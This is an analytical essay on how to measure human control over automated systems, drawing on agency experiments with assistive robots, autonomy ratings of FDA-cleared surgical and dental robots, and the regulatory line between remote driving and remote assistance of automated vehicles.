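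*An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2021) describes a wheelchair with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the chair followed the joystick. At the middle level, the software blocked commands that would cause a collision and passed on the rest. At the highest level, it blended the driver's commands with its own, using a share of 0.5. Sixteen people without motor impairments drove through obstacle courses while doing a distracting task on a tablet. They could ask for more or less help at any time, and their requests overrode the software's choice of level.

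Miller and colleagues then trained models to predict when the level of help would change. The most useful signals compared the person's commands with the machine's. Signals from the person alone, such as how often they gave input, were less useful. This gives some reason to look at disagreements between person and machine before counting inputs, although the models predicted changes in the level of help, not how much the person directed the machine.

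### Counting the information

Information theory offers a way to state how much an input could fix. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a reading with 256 possible values carries at most eight bits. Suppose somebody drives a small vehicle across a yard for a minute with a joystick. The joystick has two axes, and the computer records each at 8 bits, 20 times a second:

2 × 8 × 20 × 60 = 19,200 bits.

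She could instead click on a map. The click gives two 16-bit coordinates, or 32 bits in total, which is one six-hundredth as much. Either input can bring the vehicle to the same spot.

The figure for the joystick is a maximum, and the real amount is much smaller because the stick hardly moves in a twentieth of a second. If the operator makes two or three separate corrections a second, as Craik believed people do, and each carries ten bits, they add up to about 1,500 bits a minute.

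Only a few of the bits a driver sends through the control stick specify the destination. In a yard 100 metres square, about 20 bits are enough to pick out a spot to within ten centimetres. The rest determine the route and speed or correct for bumps in the ground. The corrections for bumps carry information about the ground rather than what the driver wants. She watches the screen and moves the stick to compensate, which an automatic controller with a suitable sensor could do for her. But if the yard has flower beds, some of the bits about the route express real decisions.

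A count of input bits also doesn't measure whether the input has any effect. A joystick whose human share in the blending formula is zero still produces 19,200 bits a minute. Mutual information, which measures how well the input predicts the machine's behaviour, would fix this. Accounting for earlier work is harder. The machinist's button press carries at most one bit, but her program, with two 20-bit coordinates on each of its 3,000 lines, holds up to 120,000. No count of this kind reflects importance either, since a surgeon's decision whether to remove an organ is a single bit but matters more than thousands of bits about the exact path of the knife.

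### What users feel

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. This feeling depends partly on how many options a person has. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives, and the least when they had only one.

Researchers measure the sense of agency with questionnaires or with intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between one's own action and its effect as shorter than it was. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both with people supervising a simulated aircraft. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, an alarm warned of a conflict with other traffic. The participant had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll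 wheel and press a button to engage it. The computer's share of this work varied across four levels of automation. The more it did, the longer the interval between the button press and the result seemed, which indicates a weaker sense of agency. Each conflict called for one change of heading at every level, so the size of the command cannot explain the difference.

Collier and colleagues found a similar decline with continuous input. They had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick, while software blended in a straight-line course to the can. The robot's share was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The joystick always set the speed, and the arm moved only while the person was using it. At a share of 1, the person still controlled the speed but not the direction. As the robot's share rose, people felt less agency and the arm took shorter paths. Agency scores correlated moderately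 with path length (0.52), and some people who got a lot of help still felt some control on a nearly ideal path.

In a second part, the participants could set the robot's share with a dial. In just over half of the 192 trials, the average setting was close to 0.5. In a fifth it was around 1, and in about one in twenty it was 0. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials nobody changed it during the task, so the settings near 0.5 may mostly be cases where people left the dial alone. Collier and colleagues also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were on average more satisfied with steering an assistive robot than with letting it work by itself, even though steering took more effort.

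More automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick. Their sense of agency rose with the level of automation and began to fall only above 90 per cent. This may be because the task had one clear goal, so the automation helped people do what they were already trying to do. Collier's software, by contrast, could send the arm in a direction the user had not chosen. Her team found that agency scores were lower when the arm's direction differed more from the user's command, which fits this explanation. But the tasks differed in other ways too, so the explanation is only a guess.

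A feeling of control can also be mistaken. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. The participants knew that in some trials the circle would stop regardless of the key. In half of those trials, the circle flashed when they pressed it. The flash made people feel more responsible for stopping the circle, although it played no part in stopping it. A designer could presumably make users feel more in control by adding lights and clicks. Asking users how much control they feel therefore cannot replace examining what their input does.

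Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people about four versions of a household robot. One was fully autonomous, and one learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked by itself. A hired professional steered another from a distance, and the user steered the last. The participants rated how much agency they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5. The statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the answers is approximately

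*S* = 3.4 − 0.9 *A* − 2.0 *T* + 1.0 *A T*,

where *S* is the score, *A* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, and *T* is 1 if a third party programs or operates it. The manufacturer of the fully autonomous robot counts as a third party. The model also adds about 1.3 points if the user trusts the third party. Without that trust, it predicts 3.4 for the robot that the user steers, 2.5 for the one she has taught, 1.5 for the fully autonomous one and 1.4 for the one that the professional steers.

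The professional gives the robot continuous, detailed input, so counting inputs would rank that robot with the one the user steers. But the user expects to feel about as little agency over it as over a robot that runs by itself. She expects to feel more agency over a robot she has taught than over either of these, even though she gives it no commands while it works. Participants read that they could take over the taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it was doing, while the description of the fully autonomous robot mentioned no such option. The ability to intervene may therefore explain some of the difference.

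The survey was small, nobody used a robot, and all the participants were between 18 and 34. Their preferences also varied with the task. They mostly favoured the two robots that work by themselves for watering plants and fetching the mail, but their first choice for making a snack for a child with allergies was overwhelmingly the robot they would steer themselves.

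## Surgical robots: applying the criterion to real devices

In surgery, the distinction between discrete and continuous control has one formal role, which is to separate Level 1 from Level 2 of the scale that Yang and colleagues proposed. They offered the scale as one possible framework to stimulate discussion, in a two-page editorial that grew out of a February 2016 meeting. Reviewers have since used it to rate individual products, though it may not be detailed enough for that.

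| Level | Name | The robot's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the user's commands, even if it scales her movements down | Controls every movement |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task by itself | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes when necessary (discrete control) |
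| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Works out strategies and performs a task without close oversight | Selects a strategy or approves the robot's choice |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

Level 1 depends on whether the robot guides the movement, Level 2 on whether the human's control is discrete, Level 3 on who works out how to do the task, and Level 4 on whether the robot makes medical decisions. A robot can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. For example, software could plan a biopsy for a doctor to approve and then leave her to push in the needle herself, which meets the condition for Level 3 but not Level 2.

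Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues define "discrete control" more exactly in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*. At Level 1, the surgeon closes the control loop for the whole procedure. At Level 2, they use "discrete control" to mean that control switches to the machine for the length of a task and then back to the surgeon. On their reading, the boundary between the levels depends on who corrects the movement.

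### A leg that follows its wearer

Yang and colleagues illustrate their scale with artificial legs as well as surgical robots, but the legs fit it badly. They place prostheses that follow the user's commands at Level 0 and leg devices that help with balance at Level 1. An active leg prosthesis that senses its wearer's desire to move, and adjusts without her direct attention, is at Level 3.

The wearer of the Level 3 leg influences it at every step. If she slows down, turns or stops, the leg has to follow at once, so her input is about as continuous as input can be. She doesn't select or approve a strategy, which is the human's role under the definition of Level 3. If continuity of control were the only criterion, the leg would belong at Level 1 or below.

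The wearer's lack of attention probably explains the rating, but attention is a different measure from the pattern of her inputs. People also walk on healthy legs without attending to their knees, and we still consider them in control of their walking. A better argument for Level 3 is that the leg has to predict whether its wearer will climb a step or sit down, and adjust accordingly. That is a kind of planning, and perhaps she approves the plan by carrying on. But her approval takes no separate act, and an observer could not tell it from continuous control.

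*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) points out that no universal standard defines levels of autonomy for surgical robots, and that the Yang scale needs more detail for each kind of medical robot. Designers want a leg exoskeleton to merge with the user's movement, while a surgical robot extends the surgeon's abilities. The user of an artificial leg is also the patient, whereas a surgical patient is often sedated. The paper therefore presents a version of the scale for surgery alone, which became one of the sources for the largest count of robots by autonomy level.

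### Forty-nine cleared robots

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from three FDA databases, read 6,445 reports in full and found that 1,620 of those concerned 49 different robots. Manufacturers have to submit a new report when they modify a device, so there were about 33 reports per robot. Lee and colleagues put 42 robots at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

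They had first rewritten the definitions. Their Level 0 covers only devices without robotic equipment, which excludes all robots. They moved teleoperation up to Level 1, alongside tremor filtering and robots that constrain the surgeon's hand. The same da Vinci robot is therefore at Level 0 on the original scale and Level 1 on theirs. For the same reason, their finding that 86 per cent of robots are at Level 1 does not conflict with the statement by Attanasio and colleagues that commercial surgical robotics rests solidly at Level 0. Without assigning a level, Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) report in *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery* that more than 4,000 surgical robots were in daily use, fully controlled by skilled surgeons.

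Lee and colleagues also redefined the upper levels. On the original scale, a robot that selects a strategy and asks the surgeon to approve it is at Level 3. On their scale, Level 3 is reserved for robots that propose plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise. A robot that selects the best plan itself and asks only for approval can reach Level 4 if it can also finish the procedure without the surgeon's help.

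Each robot's level is based on its highest capability, so a robot that works by itself for one minute of an hour's operation and another that does so for fifty minutes can both be at Level 2. This rule is sensible for a regulator, because one automated movement may be enough to injure someone, but it shows little about how much of the operation the surgeon directs.

One researcher screened the records and identified the robots, and the article reports no measure of agreement between raters on the levels. Disagreement would matter most for the small groups. If a second rater moved two of the four Level 2 robots to Level 1, the number at Level 2 would halve, while the share at Level 1 would rise only from 86 to 90 per cent. The finding that most cleared robots need continuous control is therefore fairly secure. The gradual shift towards task automation that Lee and colleagues report since 2017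 is much less secure, because it consists of three new robots at Level 2.

The definitions have continued to change as other writers repeat the figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, gives the same 86 and 6 per cent, but describes the 6 per cent at Level 3 as able to perform tasks such as suturing or handling tissue. The three robots in that group mill bone, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and none of them sutures.

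### Direct and continuous control

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues define Level 1 in almost the same words, so the FDA's reasoning implies that every cleared robot is at Level 1. Lee and colleagues, however, place seven of the 49 cleared robots at other levels.

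Some of the exceptions are older than the term, which dates from 2015. The biopsy robot and the hair robot first received clearance in 2011. (Lee and colleagues grouped older versions with the newest one, so the 2011 models may have done less by themselves.)

Regulation may also affect how much input a device requires. In joint replacement, Stryker's Mako and the older ROBODOC both cut bone to fit an implant. ROBODOC drives the cutter itself, while Mako has the surgeon move it by hand until a virtual fixture stops her at the planned boundary. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, see little technological reason for her to hold the tool. They attribute this design more to the FDA approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand over to a computer.

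A surgeon using Mako holds the cutting tool, so her input is continuous, but she does not have much more control over the result than she would with ROBODOC. With either machine, the plan sets the outer limit of the cut. Mako lets her choose how fast and in what order to remove the bone inside that limit, and she can react at once if something feels wrong. These advantages are real, but much smaller than one would expect from the number of movements she makes, which is in the thousands with Mako and hardly any with ROBODOC.

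Yip and Das use a four-step scale: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. They put the da Vinci under direct control, Mako's arm under shared control and ROBODOC under supervised autonomy. Their scale doesn't use the number of inputs, and it separates Mako from teleoperated robots, while Lee and colleagues put both at Level 1.

### One kind of robot at four levels

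The numbered scales produce more disagreement. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses the Yang scale to rate milestones in the history of surgical robots. *Surgery 4.0* (August 2026) also uses a six-level scale. The table compares their ratings with those of Lee and Attanasio. A dash means the paper gives no clear rating.

| Device | Attanasio and colleagues | Rivero-Moreno and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *Surgery 4.0* |
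|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci and similar teleoperated systems | 0 | 0 for the device, 1 or 2 for operations | 1 | 1 |
| Active bone-milling robots | – | ROBODOC 0 (1992) and 2 (2000), TSolution One 3 | TSolution One 3 | 4, no product named |
| STAR (sews bowel) | 2 | 3 | Not cleared, so not covered | – |
| Corindus robots (steer wires through blood vessels) | 1, for one automated movement | – | CorPath GRX 2 | – |
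| AquaBeam (removes prostate tissue with a water jet) | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Radiosurgery robots | – | CyberKnife 2–3 | Excluded | 4, no product named |

The ratings of bone-milling robots vary most. ROBODOC first prepared a patient's thigh bone for a hip implant in 1992. THINK Surgical later sold ROBODOC, whose successor is the TSolution One, so the ratings of 0, 2 and 3 apply to a product line that changed over time. *Surgery 4.0* rates active bone-milling robots in general at Level 4. It describes a surgeon who validates a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy, and a robot that then removes the bone in a programmed sequence, which fits the same product line.

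The rating of 0 is hard to defend, and Rivero-Moreno and colleagues do not explain it. They define Level 0 as the surgeon alone controlling the motion, but Yip and Das describe ROBODOC as working almost like a milling machine on an autonomous route. In their entry for 2000, at Level 2, Rivero-Moreno and colleagues mention a computer system for planning knee replacements. But a planning system affects who prepares the cut, and could not by itself make a robot that the surgeon steers mill bone without her.

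Whether the TSolution One belongs at Level 2 or Level 3 depends on whether the plan is attributed to the surgeon or the software. The software designs a procedure for the individual patient and the surgeon reviews it, which is enough for Level 3 under Yang's short definition. Rivero-Moreno et al. and Lee et al. also expect a Level 3 robot to observe the surgical site and update its plan as it works. Rivero-Moreno et al. report that the TSolution One cannot distinguish between tissue types and only carries out scheduled cuts, so Level 2 would suit it better by their own definition.

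*Surgery 4.0* assigns Level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, performs the step that changes the tissue, while acknowledging that the autonomy is programmed rather than learned. On the Yang scale, however, a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and a mill that follows a validated plan makes none. If replacing the hand were enough for Level 4, it would be hard to distinguish that level from Levels 2 and 3, where robots also perform tasks by themselves.

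Rivero-Moreno and colleagues first rated the da Vinci itself, then operations performed with it. They put the machine at Level 0 when the FDA approved it in 2000, the first robot-assisted prostate removal in 2001 at Level 1, and the da Vinci's first removals of tumours at the base of the tongue in 2005 at Level 2. The later operations may well have been harder, but the surgeon still steered the instruments. The rise from 0 to 2 probably reflects the difficulty or novelty of the surgery, since nothing in the table indicates that the robot had taken over a task.

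The reviewers seem to have had different versions of STAR in mind. Attanasio and colleagues describe the 2016 version under Level 2. In that version, the surgeon outlined the join and the robot worked out the position of each stitch. Yang and colleagues cite the same work for their Level 2 example. Later versions could propose the whole plan for approval, which fits Level 3. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues assign Level 3 to the 2016 procedure, but they describe a robot that plans from the thickness and structure of the tissue, which sounds like a later version.

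Lee and colleagues excluded radiation robots because these make no incision, but one of them, CyberKnife, could reasonably be classed as Level 3. According to Yip and Das, the surgeon marks the regions of interest on a scan, software calculates the beams, and the surgeon adjusts the plan. During treatment, the robot tracks the patient's breathing using markers on a vest, checks them against periodic X-ray images and adjusts its aim as the tumour moves. It therefore generates a plan and corrects for changes during treatment, which the TSolution One seems to do only in part.

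Attanasio and colleagues also describe some commercial robots inconsistently. They first say the commercial platforms have no autonomy, and include AquaBeam in the picture of them. Later they call AquaBeam a remarkable example of a Level 2 system in the operating room. The surgeon marks the outline of the prostate on an ultrasound image, and the water jet removes the tissue by itself. The later description is better, and Lee and colleagues agree with it.

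### Level 2 with a hand on the controls

AquaBeam is the only one of Lee's four Level 2 robots that clearly fits Yang's idea of discrete control. With the other three, the surgeon gives continuous input during much of the work.

The TMINI, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is a handheld robotic tool for knee surgery. The surgeon holds it throughout, while it follows a plan based on a CT scan and automatically compensates for her hand movements. If her hand drifts three millimetres to the left, the tool can shift its working end three millimetres to the right. Two control loops run at the same time. The surgeon brings the tool to the bone and keeps it within reach of the planned position, and the tool makes the fine corrections.

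A record of the surgeon's hand would show continuous input, which suggests Level 1. Lee and colleagues also use a definition of Level 2 in which the robot does not need the surgeon's continuous direct control over its movements. They class tremor filtering as Level 1, and compensating for hand movement is similar to it. But unlike a tremor filter, the TMINI keeps to the plan even if the surgeon moves her hand on purpose, which might justify Level 2. Yip and Das avoid the problem by classing another handheld orthopaedic tool, the Precision Freehand Sculptor, as shared control.

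The CorPath GRX combines the two kinds of input over time. A doctor sits at a remote workstation and uses a joystick and a touch screen to move thin wires and other devices through a patient's blood vessels. The robot also has a set of automated movements. Attanasio and colleagues describe one called "Rotate-on-Retraction", which turns the wire when the doctor pulls it back. The turn makes the wire easier to steer into the correct branch.

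They discuss this movement under Level 1, as assistance with an action that the doctor has started. Lee and colleagues put the robot at Level 2, counting its automated movements as its highest capability. If those movements take up two minutes of a 40-minute procedure, the doctor steers a Level 2 robot for 95 per cent of the time. Even during the other two minutes, her pull on the joystick may trigger the rotation, so a joystick log might not show that control had passed to the robot.

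The last of the four, the Senhance, is a keyhole surgery system with automated camera control. It can also use the surgeon's gaze to direct the camera. She may therefore be steering the instruments by hand while the robot moves the camera. The gaze input is continuous, and she may give it without meaning to, because she would look at the tissue anyway. A single level for the Senhance has to cover both the instruments and the camera, though the surgeon's part in each is different.

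Planning can raise a robot's level even when the doctor does much of the physical work. The Mona Lisa 2.0, the biopsy robot at Level 3, proposes where to take samples from the prostate, and the doctor can change the proposal. The robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper that limits the needle's depth, which suggests that the doctor still inserts the needle. If so, the doctor does more of the physical work than with AquaBeam, which removes tissue by itself, but the Mona Lisa ranks one level higher because it does more of the planning.

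### Dental robots, step by step

Dental implant robots are easier to compare in this way because they do similar jobs in similar steps. The dentist plans the position of the implant on a scan. A person or the robot then brings the handpiece (the tool that holds the drill) to the site, drills the hole and inserts the implant. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, from July 2026, sets out who moves the handpiece at each step.

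| Step | Yomi (Level 1) | Remebot (Level 2, semi-active) | Yakebot (Level 2, active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the handpiece to the site | Dentist | Dentist | Robot, after the dentist has shown it the way |
| Drill the hole | Dentist, along the path the robot allows | Robot | Robot |
| Insert the implant | Dentist, along the path the robot allows | Robot | Robot |

The scale works well at the drilling step. Yomi and Remebot both follow the planned angle and depth, so the change from Level 1 to Level 2 mainly affects whether the dentist or the robot advances the drill and reacts to the bone. A dentist who plans the position by hand and approves it may have decided just as much about where the implant goes with either robot.

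The scale places Remebot and Yakebot at the same level, although Yakebot also automates the approach. The dentist drags Yakebot's handpiece into the mouth and out again, and the robot records and repeats the movement. The dentist therefore chooses the route past the teeth, just as SUPERMAN's operator determined the paths she recorded.

During the automatic steps, the dentist can intervene with a foot pedal or buttons. A count of her inputs would not include her supervision or the involvement of the manufacturer's engineers, who are often present when dentists use robots of this kind. An engineer may add human judgment to the operation, but this doesn't change the dentist's level on the scale.

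### Rating four functions separately

Another way to describe these robots is by the four functions in the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the familiar scale from 0 to 5 simplifies these functions into one number.

Reducing the four functions to six levels loses a good deal of information. Even if the surgeon and robot never share a function, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the functions between them, so six levels cannot distinguish them all. Sharing functions adds many more combinations. The TSolution One illustrates the detail that the four functions preserve.

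| Function | Surgeon's part in milling the bone | Robot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Reviews the plan | Software designs the plan for the patient's anatomy |
| Select | Decides whether to use the plan | None |
| Execute | None while the cutter runs normally | Mills the bone |
| Monitor | Watches the screen and the cutting tool | Keeps the cutter to the planned path |

Separating the functions makes the conflicting ratings easier to understand. *Surgery 4.0* based its rating of 4 on execution, which the robot performs almost entirely. Lee and colleagues gave a 3 mainly because the robot's software also generates the plan. Someone who regards the surgeon as the real source of the plan, because she reviews it and can reject it, would give a 2. All three could agree on every entry in the table and still give different ratings. Only the 0 for ROBODOC remains unexplained, because no entry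 in the table shows the surgeon controlling the cutter's motion by hand.

The scheme also distinguishes between robots at the same level. The Mona Lisa and the TSolution One are both at Level 3, and in both the software proposes a plan and the doctor decides whether to use it. They differ in execution if the doctor inserts the Mona Lisa's biopsy needle by hand.

Nothing in the table depends on how often the surgeon acts. This improves on counting inputs, but it requires someone to know what the software and the surgeon did both before and during the operation.

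Monitoring is the hardest function to assign. The robot's control system can detect that the cutter has strayed from its path, but if it cannot tell bone from other tissue, it may follow the path exactly and still cut tissue it should avoid. The surgeon can see the tissue, but cannot judge a deviation of a fraction of a millimetre by eye. Both monitor the milling, but for different errors, and an entry of "shared" would hide that neither can do the other's part.

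The table also covers only the milling. In the ROBODOC procedure that Yip and Das describe, a person has to place titanium pins in the patient's leg before the scan so that the robot can later find the bone. A person also has to open the joint and fit the implant. Each of these steps would need its own table, following the task-by-task approach of *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*.

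Lee and colleagues object that the IEC report concentrates on technical measures and neglects how people and robots interact, which matters for safety. The four functions do leave out who may stop the robot and who is responsible for the result. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026, proposes reporting each of these separately, along with what the robot can do, what its software can recommend and how far the work can proceed without continuous input. *The robotic PIANO* proposes that each automated function come with a statement of its conditions of use, how it can fail and how it will hand control back. For a bone-milling robot, that statement would have to cover what happens if the cutter stops halfway through the cavity, and whether the surgeon can then finish the cut by hand.

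## Remote driving and remote assistance of vehicles

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), from which many rules for automated road vehicles take their terms, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task by a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself, so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The standard makes this distinction without using the words "continuous" or "discrete". The April 2021 edition is current, but the wording may change because the ISO/SAE version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now marked "to be revised".

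The definitions of "real-time" remote driving and "event-driven" remote assistance depend more on what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task than on how often the person acts. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), which adapts the standard's terms for state regulations, lists the parts of that task, which include steering, controlling speed, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. Somebody who sends cars new destinations all day is therefore not driving, whereas steering a car remotely counts as driving even if it takes only five seconds a week.

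In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the committee responsible for J3016 gave the example of a car that needs to make a passing manoeuvre it cannot work out alone. If a remote person drives the car through the manoeuvre, this is remote driving, and it makes the car a Level 3 vehicle, one that relies on a person to take over. If the person instead sends instructions for the car to carry out, this is remote assistance, and the car stays at Level 4, where it needs nobody to take over within the conditions it is designed for.

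The automated-vehicle vocabulary published by Britain's national standards body, BSI (2023), used to follow J3016 on remote driving, but now adapts wording from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Under the new wording, a person also drives remotely by monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. She could therefore drive for a whole shift without touching the controls. Her input log would be empty, so an inspector would have to find out what she was supposed to be watching for.

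### Six forms of remote operation

A remote operator can steer a vehicle directly, respond to its requests for input, or use one of several methods in between. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods into six forms and, using J3016's categories, classifies three as remote driving and three as remote assistance.

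| Form | What the remote person supplies | What the car does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, throttle and braking | Carries out the commands | Remote driving |
| Shared control | The same | Overrides commands that it judges unsafe | Remote driving |
| Trajectory guidance | A path, with a speed for each part of it | Keeps to the path and the speeds | Remote driving |
| Waypoint guidance | Points that form a path | Plans its own movement along the path | Remote assistance |
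| Interactive path planning | A choice among paths that the software proposes | Refines the chosen path and follows it | Remote assistance |
| Perception modification | A correction to what the car has detected | Plans and drives as usual | Remote assistance |

The boundary between remote driving and remote assistance falls between trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance, but the operator's input can be the same in both. In Kay and Thorpe's 1995 design, the operator clicks on points in a camera image and sets a speed for each. Majstorović and colleagues class this as trajectory guidance, and therefore as remote driving, because the car follows the points strictly. If the car adjusted the path to suit what its sensors detected, the same clicks would count as waypoint guidance, which is remote assistance.

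Trajectory guidance can also resemble ordinary steering. In one version, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, and the software turns each command into a short trajectory that ends in a standstill. In another, she supplies segments of several metres, and the car stops at the end of each unless she has added the next. If the segments are five metres long and the car travels at nine kilometres an hour, she has to supply one every two seconds. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) calls having to supply segments constantly a significant drawback and suggests a mouse and keyboard for drawing longer paths.

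Too few studies have directly compared the six forms so far to rank them by how well they work. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one study that compared trajectory guidance with direct control. Trajectory guidance worked better with delay and on slippery roads but took longer. One would expect this, because it moves the correcting loop into the vehicle, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for the arm on the Moon. One other study found that perception modification put less mental load on operators than direct control did. Shared control has been compared four times, always with direct control.

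Perception modification, at the bottom of the table, requires the least input from the remote worker, but it can give her more authority over safety than a form that requires much more. Suppose a car stops for a cardboard box that it cannot identify. The remote worker outlines the box and marks the area as free space, and the car drives on. She has removed the box from the list of things the car will avoid, without planning a path or steering. If the box contains a car battery, the car's obstacle check may no longer help. The check would have stayed in place if she had drawn a path through the box instead.

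### A worker who draws a path

The hardest case combines trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance. A car has stopped behind a lorry that is unloading. A remote worker looks at the camera images and draws a line around the lorry, over the centre of the road and back. The car follows the line and brakes if its sensors detect anything in the way.

This is arguably remote driving because the definition includes performing part of the dynamic driving task, and planning a manoeuvre is part of that task. The worker planned this one by choosing the side on which to pass, the distance from the lorry and the place to cross the centre line. The car also checks only for what it can recognise. If the line crosses wet concrete or passes on the wrong side of a police officer's cone, the sensors may detect no obstacle, and the worker's judgment is then the only protection.

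On the other side, J3016 excludes choosing waypoints from the driving task, and a drawn line is a series of waypoints. The worker also finished drawing before the car moved, so it is hard to call her work real-time performance. The strongest point comes from FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated vehicles, which says that a remote driver performs or completes the work of detecting and responding to objects and events, and has the authority to overrule the car's software on steering and speed. The worker does not handle whatever turns up on the way, and she cannot make the car continue when it has braked.

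J3016 excludes waypoint selection from the dynamic driving task as an example of a strategic function, along with trip scheduling. A waypoint half a metre to the left of a lorry is hardly strategic, so the exclusion is weak evidence that placing one is not driving. Setting the path in advance is not decisive either, because a driver at the wheel also plans a few seconds ahead. The remaining question is what happens when the planned path turns out to be wrong.

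Suppose two remote workers use a mouse to draw the same line for their cars to follow, and a traffic cone then falls onto each line. The first car steers around the cone and returns to the line. It has planned part of the manoeuvre itself, so "assistance" describes the worker's part well. The second car can only stop and wait for a new line. Its software controls the brakes, but only the worker can correct the path, so there is a good case that she is driving, at least as far as steering is concerned, even though she gave the same input as the first worker. J3016 has no category for someone who controls only the steering or only the braking.

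### Licences, delay and liability

In California, the classification determines whether the worker needs a permit. The state announced in April 2026 that it had adopted new rules (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). They require a remote driver to have an individual permit, the right licence for the type of vehicle and a record free of certain traffic violations. A remote assistant needs no permit, though the manufacturer must keep records of her driving licence.

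California's DMV first proposed permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the permit for assistants after comments that they do not perform the driving task, and because it thought permits would be an unnecessary burden for a job that people often enter and leave. The department also changed both definitions to match J3016 because companies had complained that its own versions departed from industry standards. The first reason for dropping the permit is sound for an assistant who checks whether a seat is dirty, but much weaker for one who draws paths into the oncoming lane, because she needs to know the road rules about as much as a driver does.

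The two classifications also call for different limits on delay. For remote driving, the delay that matters is the age of the picture plus the time a command takes to arrive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research indicating that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels four metres in that time. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

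When a remote worker draws a path for a stopped car, a limit on network delay would probably miss the main danger. If the worker takes eight seconds to study the scene and draw the path, a pedestrian can walk eleven metres in that time, while a network delay of 250 milliseconds adds only 35 centimetres. Setting an expiry time for the advice and checking the road as the car sets off would help more. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reports controls that prevent its vehicles from carrying out expired commands. If drawing a path counted as driving, a regulator might instead impose a tighter limit on network delay, which would do little about the time the worker takes.

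Responsibility for a mistake also depends on whether the worker is assisting or driving. Under California's definitions, a vehicle is in autonomous mode while its automated system performs the driving task, and a police officer who sees it break a traffic rule in that mode can issue a notice to the manufacturer. When the vehicle is not in autonomous mode, the person driving it counts as the driver. If the car crosses a solid line along the path the worker drew, the notice goes to the manufacturer if she was assisting, but she may be answerable if she was driving.

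The difference between remote driving and remote assistance may matter less to an injured cyclist, because an employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence and the same company could pay in either case. However, the cyclist would have to prove different things. A claim about remote driving would concern what a careful driver would have done with the same images. A claim about remote assistance would probably also concern whether the car should have refused the proposed path, and the evidence for that is in software the company controls.

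### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators of automated vehicles what their remote staff do. His office published their letters together, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the lorry company Aurora. The table combines the letters with later answers to the senator's staff. Delays are one-way.

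| Company | Most that remote staff can do | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | None given |
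| Waymo | Suggest paths, or move a stopped car at 2 mph (used only in training) | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

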